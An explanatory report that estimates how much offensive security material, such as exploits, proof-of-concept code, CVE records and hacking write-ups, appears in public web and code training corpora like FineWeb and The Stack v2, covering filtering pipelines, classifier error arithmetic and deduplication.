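# How Much Offensive Security Material Is in Public Web and Code Corpora

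## What counts as offensive security material, and how does it enter a training corpus?

Offensive security material is text or code that shows how to attack a computer system, whatever its author's purpose. Much of it is public. Security researchers publish code that exploits software flaws, teachers write guides to hacking, and players in hacking competitions post their solutions. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from very large collections of web pages and source code, known as corpora, which include this material. A developer who wants a model that knows less about hacking could filter it out before training. The drawbacks of filtering depend on how much of this material there is, which depends on what one counts.

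Cybersecurity text is a much wider class than offensive security material. It covers everything written about computer security, including password advice, antivirus product pages and news of data breaches, and most of it would not help an attacker.

### Six kinds of material

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. A proof of concept, or PoC, demonstrates that someone can trigger the vulnerability, but often stops short of a usable attack. A typical PoC would be a ten-line script that crashes an outdated music player by giving it a very long file name. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual PoC report as a small piece of code with steps for triggering the flaw, along with details such as the software version and the sign that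 the trigger worked. The study uses reports from 13 platforms, including dedicated exploit archives and ordinary bug trackers, such as the one for the PHP programming language. Defenders use PoCs to check whether a scanner's alarm is real, and developers use them to check whether a patch has fixed the flaw. The best-known archive is Exploit-DB. OffSec, which sells security training, describes it in *About The Exploit Database* as a free public service for penetration testers and vulnerability researchers.

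Vulnerability records describe flaws, usually without showing how to attack them. The main catalogue is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which has one numbered record for each vulnerability it lists (CVE Program, *About CVE*). The numbers help people who patch systems know that they are all talking about the same flaw, though some publicly disclosed flaws never get one. An invented entry might read: versions of a photo-gallery plug-in before 2.4 let any logged-in user open other people's private albums. The MITRE corporation maintains the catalogue with US government sponsorship, according to NIST, the US standards institute. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) reports that 506 organisations have authority to publish entries, including software vendors and national emergency response teams. NIST's own National Vulnerability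 Database (NVD) adds severity and product details to the entries.

Penetration testing guides collect techniques for breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. A harmless example is a page on how to check whether a file server allows access without a password. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) used several such guides to train a cybersecurity model, including the HackTricks wiki and the tutorial site Null Byte. It also used the blog of 0xdf, who publishes capture-the-flag (CTF) write-ups. In a CTF competition, players attack deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string, the flag, which in an easy challenge might be in a photograph's metadata. A write-up is a worked solution to one of these challenges or to a practice machine.

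Malware source is the readable code of harmful programs such as viruses and ransomware. Criminals wrote some of it, while researchers and teachers publish samples for study, such as a classroom virus that copies itself once inside a test folder and then stops. Attack tools automate parts of an attack. Metasploit, which security professionals use, packages exploits as ready-made modules. Nuclei, a scanner, runs short templates that its users write and share. A mild one requests a single web page to check whether a router still shows its factory login screen.

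Security professionals have long argued about whether to publish this material. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts the dispute between full disclosure, which makes a flaw public to force the vendor to act, and responsible disclosure, which gives the vendor time to prepare a patch first. The flaw is eventually published under both approaches. On teaching, the scholars reviewed in the paper conclude that competent defenders have to learn attack techniques, and they ask for safeguards such as codes of conduct and supervision.

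GitHub, the largest host of source code, removed some exploits, including one for the ProxyLogon flaw, and researchers objected. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) then explicitly permitted dual-use security research, meaning work that serves both defence and attack. The policy itself, *Active Malware or Exploits*, cites the educational value of such content and bans direct support for unlawful attacks. So most authors appear to be defenders, teachers or researchers, though the evidence is what platforms and professions say about themselves rather than a census. Attackers can still use material written for defence, teaching or research.

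### Narrow and broad definitions

The narrowest definition covers only working exploits, meaning code that does real damage or gives its user real access when run against a vulnerable machine. It excludes PoCs that only crash a program, CVE records, and most write-ups, because the targets in those write-ups exist only for practice.

The broadest proposals for keeping dangerous knowledge out of training would remove every CVE record and general explanations of memory errors, such as the heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory allocated to it. They would also remove text about debuggers, which let a programmer step through a running program, and fuzzers, which feed a program odd input until it breaks, although programmers use both to find ordinary bugs. Dang and colleagues found public PoCs for about a fifth of CVE entries, so a definition that includes every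 entry covers roughly five times as many vulnerabilities as one that requires a public PoC.

Critics of broad filtering object that a model that has never read about vulnerabilities will write code full of them. Supporters of filtering answer that safe programming requires knowing common bugs and how to avoid them, but that most developers don't need to know how to exploit them. This answer is convincing for exploitation techniques, but much less so for CVE records and explanations of memory errors, where describing the mistake also teaches how to avoid it.

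Governments have run into the same difficulty. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added intrusion software to its list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues report that the rule hindered routine work, such as sharing vulnerability details across borders. After a backlash, the United States declined to implement the rule as written, and negotiators narrowed its scope.

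A graded scale avoids some of this. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of when language models refuse security requests, distinguishes between security analysis, writing a PoC and executing an exploit, and scores how much an answer reduces the effort a user still needs for actual misuse. One could grade documents the same way. A CVE record saves an attacker a little work, a crash script saves more, and a finished exploit saves most of it.

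### From a blog post to a web corpus

Suppose a student posts a write-up of a practice machine on a personal blog. The usual route into a training corpus runs through Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages in repeated crawls since 2007. If the crawler reaches the blog, Common Crawl stores the raw page, layout code and all, in that crawl's snapshot. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, document how they made 96 snapshots into FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens. (A token is the unit in which developers count training text, about three quarters of an English word.)

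*FineWeb* first extracted the main text from each raw page with a program called trafilatura, which leaves out most menus and boilerplate. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, but models trained on it did worse. A blocklist then removed adult sites, and a language classifier kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. A security write-up in Russian would fail this filter but might appear in *FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus of other languages built from the pages the filter rejected.

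The next step applies quality rules, which check crude features of the text, such as length and repetition. Deduplication then removes identical or nearly identical documents. Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences and condenses these into 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents match on any one number with probability *s*, the share of their combined sequences that both contain. The method treats them as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This probability is about 77% when the documents share three quarters of their combined sequences, and about 5% when they share half.

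Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately because models trained on that data performed better than models trained on data deduplicated across the whole archive. If Common Crawl fetches the student's post in ten snapshots, FineWeb may therefore contain ten copies.

Further rules drop any line that mentions JavaScript and any page that contains a curly bracket, a character common in code. Others drop pages made up mostly of short lines, or with few lines that end in punctuation. These rules are more likely to remove a write-up full of pasted terminal output than an essay. Before release, the team also anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet.

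### From a repository to a code corpus

Code enters training corpora by another route. When a researcher uploads a PoC to a public GitHub repository, Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code, can copy it in one of its periodic crawls. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) built The Stack v2 on this archive to train StarCoder2, a coding model. A 2025 survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, still calls the dataset "the current industry standard".

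Lozhkov and colleagues used the archive as of 6 September 2023. They took only the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch, so older drafts and side branches of the PoC would be absent. About 97% of repositories had no licence on record, so they searched the files for one. They kept files with permissive licences or no licence, and excluded commercial code and copyleft code, whose licence requires anyone who reuses it to share the result on the same terms. A script that its author uploaded without a licence would therefore be kept, but it would not get into *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which includes only openly licensed code from The Stack v2.

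The team then removed machine-generated files, files with very long lines, and files with long runs of encoded data, which is how exploit authors often write the part of an attack that runs on the victim's machine. Among near-duplicates, they preferred the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, GitHub's measures of popularity. They also redacted names, passwords and IP addresses, scanned for known malware with the antivirus program ClamAV, and deleted the code of developers who had asked to be left out. A PoC's code can remain after these steps, as can its README file, which usually explains how to run it.

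The leading AI laboratories do not publish their training corpora. Penedo and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and either company may apply different rules at any of these steps. FineWeb and The Stack v2 show what was available to collect, but they do not show what a particular commercial model was trained on.

### Two ways of measuring

Researchers have estimated the amount of security material in two ways. One is to score every document in a corpus with a small model called a classifier. To define the terms for a classifier's errors, suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 500 contain offensive security material.

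| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of documents that belong to the class, here 0.5%. Recall is the share of those documents that the classifier flags, 450 out of 500 or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags, 995 out of 99,500 or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the class, 450 out of 1,445 or 31%. More than two thirds of the flagged documents are therefore harmless, even though the false positive rate is only 1%. The classifier flags 1.4% of all documents, so using that share as an estimate of prevalence would give nearly three times the true figure.

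Precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. Precision therefore changes with the corpus even when the classifier stays the same. If a sixth of the documents were offensive, the classifier above would reach a precision of 95%. Suryanto and colleagues report a similar precision of 93.8%, with 90.2% recall, on a set of test articles for the classifier they used to find cybersecurity text in FineWeb. Together with the reported accuracy of 97.3%, these scores imply that about one article in six in that set concerned cybersecurity. On a web crawl, where the subject is far rarer, the same error rates would give a much lower precision.

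Filtering documents by score also requires choosing a cut-off. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) scored FineWeb pages from 0 to 1 for relevance to cybersecurity, drew 50 texts from each band of scores and had GPT-4o judge them. Below a score of 0.003, fewer than half were judged relevant, so *PRIMUS* set the cut-off there. With a sample of 50, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the cut-off is approximate. The choice matters because a cut-off of 0.9 would have kept only a tenth as many documents.

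A classifier's training examples determine what it labels as cybersecurity text. Suryanto and colleagues used topic labels from sites such as Reddit and StackExchange, while Yu and colleagues used their own collection, which included security companies' websites. Both classifiers identify cybersecurity text but don't separate attack from defence.

The other way is to add up the items in known sources, such as Exploit-DB entries, CVE records and HackTricks pages. The analyst knows what each item is, so false positives are less of a worry. But nobody has a complete list of hacking blogs, so the total leaves some out. It can also count one exploit several times, because authors post the same code to more than one archive. And it counts published material, some of which never reaches a corpus and some of which arrives in many copies.

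## How much of a web crawl is about cybersecurity?

Two research teams have searched FineWeb for cybersecurity text, and their totals differ by a factor of six. Yu and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro counted 15.3 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the corpus. Suryanto and colleagues counted 89.8 billion, about 0.5%. At 100,000 words per book, the totals are equivalent to 115,000 and 670,000 books. Both include text about defence as well as attack, and the offensive share is unknown.

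For comparison, mathematics makes up slightly less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), which labelled 23.6 billion web pages by subject. Cybersecurity is therefore about as common on the web as mathematics by the higher count, and about a fifth as common by the lower one.

### The Trend Micro count

Yu and colleagues started with about 675,000 hand-collected cybersecurity texts, more than four fifths of them short vulnerability records. To represent everything else, they drew ten times as many pages at random from FineWeb. They trained TinyBERT, a small language model, to tell the two groups apart, then used it to score every page in FineWeb. The 20.3 million pages that scored above 0.003 became the Primus-FineWeb dataset.

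GPT-4o judged about half of the pages scoring near the 0.003 cut-off to be relevant, far more than the 3 in 1,000 expected if the score were a probability. The likely reason is the choice of training examples. A blog post about phishing doesn't look much like a vulnerability record, so the classifier gives it a low score even though it is on topic. The random pages used in training must also have included some security text. If 0.1% to 0.5% of them did, the classifier was trained on roughly 7,000 to 35,000 security pages labelled as unrelated to security.

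GPT-4o judged at least half of the sampled texts relevant in the bands above the cut-off, and more than 60% at higher scores. This suggests a rough lower bound of 7.7 billion tokens about cybersecurity out of the 15.3 billion, or 0.05% of FineWeb. The margin of error is wide because each band's estimate is based on 50 texts.

There is no matching upper bound. Nearly all of FineWeb scored below 0.003, and some of that text is relevant too. If only one token in a thousand were relevant, that would add another 15 billion tokens, as many as the classifier flagged. Yu and colleagues used the score bands only to choose a cut-off. Multiplying each band's relevant share by its volume and adding up the results would give an estimate that didn't depend on a cut-off.

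### The RedSage count

Suryanto and colleagues, who built the RedSage model, used a more recent language model, ModernBERT. They trained it on a public dataset from *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool* (Pelofske, Liebrock and Urias, 2021).

Pelofske and colleagues labeled texts by forum, tag or subject category rather than one by one. They counted a Reddit post as cybersecurity if it came from any of 40 security forums, and a StackExchange question if it carried a security tag. For research papers, they searched the preprint site arXiv for security terms and kept the papers in its cryptography and security category. The non-cybersecurity texts came from Reddit's 100 most popular forums, StackExchange questions without those tags, and arXiv papers in other categories. About 218,000 of the 9.27 million texts (2.4%) counted as cybersecurity.

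This method requires few resources and picks up slang that a keyword list would miss, but it also misclassifies some posts. For example, a post asking which laptop to buy counts as cybersecurity if it appears in a hacking forum.

Suryanto and colleagues trained a classifier on 4.62 million examples after dropping very short texts. It flagged 125 million of FineWeb's 24.5 billion documents as being about cybersecurity. They named the resulting dataset CyberFineWeb and report that it contains 0.51% of FineWeb's documents and 0.52% of its tokens.

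The accompanying text gives 0.77%, which matches neither. That figure may be a ratio of file sizes. The paper lists FineWeb at 46,934 GB, and 0.77% of that is 361 GB, or four bytes per flagged token, which is about right for uncompressed English. FineWeb as a whole averages only 2.7 bytes per token, which suggests that its files are compressed. If so, 0.77% is a ratio of uncompressed to compressed text and overstates the share. The figures in the table are safer to use.

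The flagged share also rose steadily between the 2013 and late 2024 crawls. Suryanto and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the growing importance of cybersecurity. The rise could also reflect changes in which sites Common Crawl visits, or more website notices about passwords and privacy, some of which could be misclassified as cybersecurity content. If the rise is real, a corpus built mainly from recent crawls will have a higher share than FineWeb's average.

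### Why the two counts differ

The two teams used different versions of FineWeb. Trend Micro's newest crawl dates from early 2024, according to the dataset card, *Primus FineWeb*, while Suryanto and colleagues included all crawls up to December 2024. The version history of *FineWeb* (2024) lists nine crawls added in between. These additions and some reprocessing of existing crawls increased FineWeb from about 15 trillion tokens to 17.2 trillion.

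This explains little of the gap. If security text were twice as common in the 2.2 trillion new tokens as in the corpus overall, about 23 billion of the 89.8 billion tokens found by the RedSage classifier would be there. The remaining 67 billion, in the older part, would still be more than four times the Trend Micro total.

The choice of cut-off doesn't obviously explain the gap either. A classifier with two labels normally picks the one that scores above 0.5, and Yu and colleagues used a far more lenient cut-off. A cut-off of 0.9 would have kept 1.21 billion tokens, or 0.008% of FineWeb, and widened the gap to 74-fold. But scores from two classifiers are not on the same scale, so a strict cut-off on one may correspond to a lenient cut-off on the other.

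A classifier's cut-off can greatly change how common a subject appears to be. Hojel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find mathematical pages in a sample of 104.6 million. It kept 3.8% of the sample with a cut-off of 0.5 and 47.9% with a cut-off of 0.1. When a much larger language model labelled the same pages by subject, it classed only 0.5% as mathematics, including 98% of the pages from a list of known mathematics sites. Using the simple classifier's output to measure prevalence would therefore have overstated the share of mathematics by a factor of about 8 or 96, depending on the cut-off.

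That leaves the training labels, which are probably the main cause. The RedSage examples included academic cryptography as well as forum posts, in which users ask everyday questions in informal language. A classifier trained on these should accept a wider range of pages than one trained mostly on vulnerability records.

Such disagreements are common. FineMath is a well-regarded dataset of mathematical web pages that another team selected with its own classifier. Hojel and colleagues labelled only 61.9% of its documents as mathematics, and much of the rest as physics and economics. For cybersecurity, the direct test would be to run both classifiers on the same pages and read a sample of those that only one flagged.

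### Checking the RedSage figure

Suryanto and colleagues tested their classifier on about 2,460 web articles, where it reached 93.8% precision, 90.2% recall and 97.3% accuracy. If precision and recall refer to the cybersecurity class, we can calculate the false positive rate from these three figures.

Let *π* be the share of test articles that were about cybersecurity. The classifier missed 9.8% of these, or 0.098*π* of all articles. It correctly flagged 0.902*π*, and since 6.2% of everything it flagged was wrong, its false alarms came to 0.902*π* × 0.062 / 0.938, or about 0.060*π*. Misses and false alarms together must equal the 2.7% of articles it got wrong:

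0.098*π* + 0.060*π* = 0.027

This gives *π* = 17%. The false positive rate, the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless articles, is 0.060*π* / (1 − *π*), or 1.2%. The classifier wrongly flagged about 25 of some 2,040 harmless articles.

On FineWeb, a false positive rate of 1.2% would produce about 300 million false alarms. Yet the classifier flagged only 125 million documents in total, right and wrong together. The contradiction also appears if one tries to solve for prevalence. The flagged share *q* equals *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, so

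*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.0051 − 0.0123) / (0.902 − 0.0123) = −0.8%

Prevalence cannot be negative, so the false positive rate on FineWeb must be lower than it was on the test articles, and no higher than 0.51%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 25 errors in 2,040 articles give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.8%. The published scores may instead be averages over both classes. The F1 score gives some reason to suspect this. It should be the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but the paper reports 91.4%, while its stated precision and recall give 92.0%. Even if the scores are averages, the false positive rate would be about 1.0%, which is still too high.

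More likely, the harmless pages in the test set were harder to classify than those in a web crawl. Most pages in a crawl are about things like hotels, football or recipes, and a classifier can easily tell that they aren't about hacking. If the test set had more articles about computing or business, it would have produced more false alarms per harmless page.

So the test scores can't be used to correct the RedSage count. The classifier flagged 0.51% of documents, and the table shows what the true prevalence would be under different assumptions.

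| False positive rate on FineWeb | Flagged documents that are about cybersecurity | Prevalence if recall is 90% | Prevalence if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.57% | 1.02% |
| 0.1% | about 80% | 0.46% | 0.82% |
| 0.25% | about 51% | 0.29% | 0.52% |
| 0.4% | about 22% | 0.12% | 0.22% |

A difference of 0.3 percentage points in the false positive rate changes the estimate almost fourfold. Recall also affects the estimate, and it too may have been different on the web.

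Yu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they applied their classifier to a second corpus, Nemotron-CC. This time they had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, check 1,000 texts in each band of scores. Even among texts that scored above 0.98, fewer than half were about cybersecurity. They suggest that this happened because they had trained the classifier on FineWeb. They discarded the texts with the highest scores along with those with the lowest.

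Reading a random sample of FineWeb pages would show how much of the crawl is about cybersecurity. A few hundred flagged pages would be enough to estimate what share of them are really about the subject, but the unflagged pages need a much larger sample. If one in 1,000 unflagged pages were about cybersecurity, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, and a count of ten would have a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 18.

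### Other web corpora

Nemotron-CC, which NVIDIA built from Common Crawl, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which language models generated 1.9 trillion (NVIDIA, *Announcing Nemotron-CC*). Leaving out short texts, Yu and colleagues found 13.1 billion tokens with scores between 0.0075 and 0.98. That is 0.21% of the corpus, twice the share they found in FineWeb, where the lower limit was 0.003. They didn't have the computing power to use that limit for Nemotron-CC, so the comparable share would be higher still. The same classifier can therefore give quite different shares for two corpora built from Common Crawl.

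*CyberSecurity-100B* (WhitzardAgent Team, 2026) used a stricter method. Despite its name, the dataset has about 4.4 billion English tokens, mostly from a later version of Nemotron-CC. The team searched for security keywords, then scored the matching pages with a simple classifier. It also searched Ultra-FineWeb, a selection of 1.16 billion English documents from FineWeb, where about 0.22% of documents matched the keywords but only 174,554, or 0.015% of the total, scored at least 0.85. The team wanted good training text rather than a complete count, so its cut-off will have excluded many relevant pages.

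| Count | Corpus searched | Amount found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto and colleagues | FineWeb, to December 2024 | 89.8 billion tokens | 0.52% |
| Yu and colleagues, scores from 0.0075 to 0.98 | Nemotron-CC | 13.1 billion tokens | 0.21% |
| Yu and colleagues, scores above 0.003 | FineWeb, to early 2024 | 15.3 billion tokens | 0.10% |
| *CyberSecurity-100B*, scores of 0.85 or more | Ultra-FineWeb (English) | 174,554 documents | 0.015% |
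| Yu and colleagues, scores above 0.9 | FineWeb, to early 2024 | 1.21 billion tokens | 0.008% |

Essential-Web is the obvious corpus to check for an independent figure because every page has a subject label, but the labels are too broad to separate out computer security. Hojel and colleagues gave each page a three-digit code from a system compatible with the Dewey Decimal Classification, which libraries use to shelve books. In their sample of 104.6 million pages, 7.5% had the codes for computer science and software, 004 and 005. Dewey puts computer security at 005.8, and the labels stop at three digits.

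The 7.5% is still a rough ceiling, although a news story about a data breach might have a code for crime or business instead. About one computing page in 15 is about security if the RedSage share is right, or one in 75 if the Trend Micro share is. Neither seems impossible.

Anyone could narrow this down by running a security classifier on only the pages with those two codes, about 1.8 billion pages. Hojel and colleagues did something similar for mathematics, running a specialised classifier on the 116 million pages they had already identified using their labels.

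Filtering rules also affect the share. Hojel and colleagues let pages that looked like code or mathematics skip several of their quality rules, including the one that removes text that doesn't look like English. FineWeb has no such exception. A leading laboratory that wants its models to write good code has reason to keep more technical pages than FineWeb does. If it does keep more, its web data would contain a larger share of security text, but the laboratories haven't published figures that would show this.

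### How much of it is duplicated

Because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, much of its security text appears several times. When Yu and colleagues removed duplicates, their set shrank from 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion and from 20.3 million documents to 3.4 million, so each document had appeared six times on average. For text scoring above 0.9, deduplication left 0.23 billion of 1.21 billion tokens.

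Most of these copies are probably the same page collected in different crawls. NVIDIA had already deduplicated Nemotron-CC across crawls, and further deduplication of the security text that Yu and colleagues released from it removed only 8% of the tokens, reducing the total from 8.31 to 7.63 billion (*Primus-Nemotron-CC*).

Dividing 2.57 billion by FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens gives 0.02%, but that isn't security's share of the distinct text on the web, because the rest of FineWeb is full of copies too. When Hojel and colleagues built Essential-Web, they removed exact duplicates within each crawl and then across all 101 crawls. The second step alone cut the number of pages by 45.6%. Deduplicating a whole corpus would change the amount of security text a great deal but its share much less.

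The RedSage figures are harder to interpret. Suryanto and colleagues report that deduplication cut their collection by 58.4% in documents and 47.9% in tokens, to 46.8 billion tokens. But before deduplicating, they had added about 27 billion tokens of general educational text, equal to 30% of the collection's size, to stop their model from forgetting other subjects. The reported percentages compare the mixture after deduplication with the security text before it, so they understate how much was duplicated. The remaining security text could be anywhere from about 20 billion tokens, if nearly all the general text survived, to the full 46.8 billion, if none of it did.

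Yu and colleagues also tested whether duplicates help a model learn. They trained one Llama 3.1 8B model, an open model from Meta, on the 0.23 billion deduplicated tokens that scored above 0.9, and another on a random sample of the same size that still contained duplicates. The first did clearly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, so a model learns more from distinct text than from the same amount of repeated text. The deduplicated total is therefore a better guide to how much there is to learn, but the full total is better for estimating how much text a filter would have to remove.

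### Specialist collections

Companies that build security models have assembled collections of similar size. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Cisco trained on 5.1 billion tokens. Cisco's own crawler started from security websites and followed links only from pages that a filter marked as relevant. It collected 4 TiB of raw data, which cleaning and filtering reduced to 25 GiB of text.

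That is a yield of 0.6%, which is close to the RedSage share of FineWeb only by coincidence. Cisco's crawler targeted security sites, so relevant pages were far more common in its crawl than on the web at large, and much of the reduction came from removing page layout and other code.

Kassianik and colleagues chose not to use FineWeb because they thought it would lack some of the most useful material. Security text is full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so FineWeb's language filter can misclassify it as non-English. They found that the filter's threshold would exclude some CVE descriptions. Counts based on FineWeb therefore miss some of the web's security text, including some of the most technical.

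In *SecureBERT 2.0*, Aghaei, Jain and colleagues (2025), another Cisco team, describe a larger collection for a model that analyses security documents. It contains 13.6 billion tokens of text, of which 12.2 billion came from a broad web crawl filtered with keywords and small classifiers. They don't give the size of the original crawl, so we can't calculate what share of it was about security. They counted code separately and found only about 269,000 tokens of it in the web portion, one for every 45,000 tokens of text. Even if their method missed most of the code, security pages on the web seem to be overwhelmingly prose.

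These totals fall between the deduplicated Trend Micro count and the RedSage count, but they are weak evidence of how much security text exists, because developers stop collecting when they have enough or run out of money. Suryanto and colleagues trained on only the most recent quarter of their deduplicated mixture, 11.7 billion tokens, to save compute. For *MiST* (2026), Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues had experts vet a small collection instead of using large volumes of raw text, then generated synthetic training data from it. This data raised average accuracy on security tests by 13.1 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. If more developers work this way, the size of their collections will be even weaker evidence of how much security text is on the web.

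### How much of it is about attack

None of these studies measures how much of the text is offensive. Their totals combine defensive material, such as guides to choosing a password, with offensive material, such as guides to stealing one.

*CyberSecurity-100B* comes closest to measuring offensive material. It assigns each document one of ten topics, including exploit write-ups, and marks documents that contain exploit or proof-of-concept code. It doesn't report how many English documents have either label, but it does report that malware analysis and vulnerabilities make up about 90% of the scored documents. Exploit write-ups are one of the other eight topics, so they must account for less than about 10%.

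The amount of offensive material may exceed this figure, because a page about a vulnerability may include a working exploit, and an analysis of a virus may reproduce its source code. The topics were also assigned by simple rules, not by people reading the pages, and the collection began with a keyword search that may have favoured some subjects.

Hand-picked collections are no better as a guide to what a web crawl contains. About a quarter of the tokens in RedSage's main curated set come from material that teaches offensive skills, because RedSage specifically looked for it.

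The uncertainty about the offensive share therefore multiplies the uncertainty about the total. If 2% of the Trend Micro count were offensive, FineWeb would contain about 0.3 billion tokens of offensive material. If 20% of the RedSage count were offensive, it would contain 18 billion, about 60 times as much. Experts could remove much of this uncertainty by reading 1,000 random pages from either collection, which would establish its offensive share to within about three percentage points.

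## How large are the vulnerability databases, hacking guides and competition write-ups?

Adding up known sources avoids the classifier errors that make the FineWeb counts so uncertain. The total is roughly 200 million tokens for one copy each of the CVE catalogue, the main attack frameworks, four popular collections of hacking guides and write-ups, and the write-ups listed on the largest CTF website. That is about the length of 1,500 books, or a little over 0.001% of FineWeb. Nearly two thirds of it is vulnerability records, which seldom explain an attack. The guides and write-ups come to about 65 million tokens, two fifths of which is estimated from an assumed average length.

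### Two published inventories

Most of these numbers come from two teams that itemised what they had collected by hand. RedSage-Seed, the main collection by Suryanto and colleagues, has 28,637 documents and 149.8 million tokens. It uses only openly accessible sources, so it leaves out commercial books. Four sources that teach offensive skills contain 37.8 million tokens in total. Manuals and other documentation for software tools account for 85 million, and encyclopaedia articles, study roadmaps and security frameworks make up the rest.

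Offensive material makes up about a quarter of RedSage-Seed, but would make up 42% without one set of 5,335 command-line cheat sheets. The set contains 59.8 million tokens, an average of about 11,000 per sheet, which is unusually long for a cheat sheet.

Primus-Seed, which Yu and colleagues used to train their classifier, is larger but contains much less about how to attack. Of its 190.9 million tokens, 98.0 million are in 559,054 vulnerability records and 65.8 million come from security companies' websites, including product descriptions and company profiles. The rest is mostly news, Wikipedia articles, book pages and short notes by Trend Micro's threat experts. The 7,301 notes on malware average 187 tokens, so they are almost certainly too short to include the malware's source code. Primus-Seed has no category for hacking guides or write-ups.

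Token counts also depend on how a team converts web pages to plain text. Both inventories include 6,636 Wikipedia articles on cybersecurity, presumably the same ones, but the articles come to 15.3 million tokens in RedSage-Seed, about 60% more than the 9.6 million in Primus-Seed. One team probably kept tables, links and reference lists that the other removed. Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are a less likely explanation, because Suryanto and colleagues also reused Primus-Seed's company and MITRE pages, and their count for those, 68.2 million, matches the original almost exactly.

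### The CVE catalogue as text

Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026, 329,934 CVE entries had a score for how likely attackers are to exploit them. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add another 89,084 by 5 December, bringing the estimated total to 419,000. More than a quarter of these entries were published in 2026.

Three teams have measured how long the entries are, with very different results:

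| What the team counted | Average tokens per record | Estimate for 419,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| NVD records (Suryanto and colleagues) | 310 | 130 million |
| Trend Micro's vulnerability records (Yu and colleagues) | 175 | 73 million |
| NVD descriptions only (Bayer and colleagues) | 71 | 30 million |

*CySecBERT* (Bayer, Kuehn and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest average, from 171,000 descriptions used to train a small security model, but it used a different tokenizer. Half of the descriptions had 58 tokens or fewer, about two sentences. The higher averages probably include more of the structured details around the description, such as product names and severity scores. A crawler collects the whole page, so 130 million is the more useful estimate for a web corpus.

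This figure may be somewhat too high for recent entries, since NIST has cut back on adding those details. Jericho (2026) found in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* that in mid-April 2026 the NVD listed 123,755 entries, over a third of the catalogue, as not scheduled to receive them. Three weeks later the number had fallen to 46,788, and Jericho could not work out what had happened to the others.

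CVE had just over 240,000 entries in October 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024). Primus-Seed has 559,054 vulnerability records, but this is not a better count of the catalogue. Trend Micro's experts also drew on government advisories and threat-sharing platforms, so the set probably describes many flaws more than once and may include some that have no CVE number. VulnDB, a commercial database, covers more than 116,000 flaws without CVE numbers, according to Jericho's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026). At 175 tokens each, they would add 20 million tokens, but a web crawler wouldn't normally collect text that customers pay for.

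### Why a record seldom explains an attack

A typical record gives the product's name, a description of the flaw in a sentence or two, a publication date, a severity score out of ten and some links. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reprints new records in this form every week. A copy of one such table on the website of the company DefendEdge has an entry for AMD's StoreMI storage software. The entry gives the type of flaw and the possible result, that an attacker could gain higher privileges and perhaps run code, but no steps for exploiting it.

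Some entries are more detailed. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of November 24, 2025* (2025) describes a flaw in a server called HexStrike AI and identifies the character an attacker would put at the start of an input. A skilled reader could reconstruct the attack from that description. Nobody seems to have counted how many records are this specific.

There is indirect evidence that most vulnerability descriptions lack details an attacker would need. Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-preview model to work out severity scores from 1,000 descriptions, allowing one or two attempts at each. It got 231 right. On a similar set of 1,000, it correctly identified the underlying type of programming mistake 728 times. They explain that descriptions often omit what access an attacker needs and how far the damage extends, so the model has to infer both, as would someone planning an attack.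 Part of the gap between the two results may also arise because a severity score combines several judgements, which leaves more room for error.

Records still help attackers choose where to look, and their links sometimes lead to working exploits. But most of the 130 million tokens would not count as offensive security material under a definition that requires text to show how to attack a system.

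### Frameworks and hacking guides

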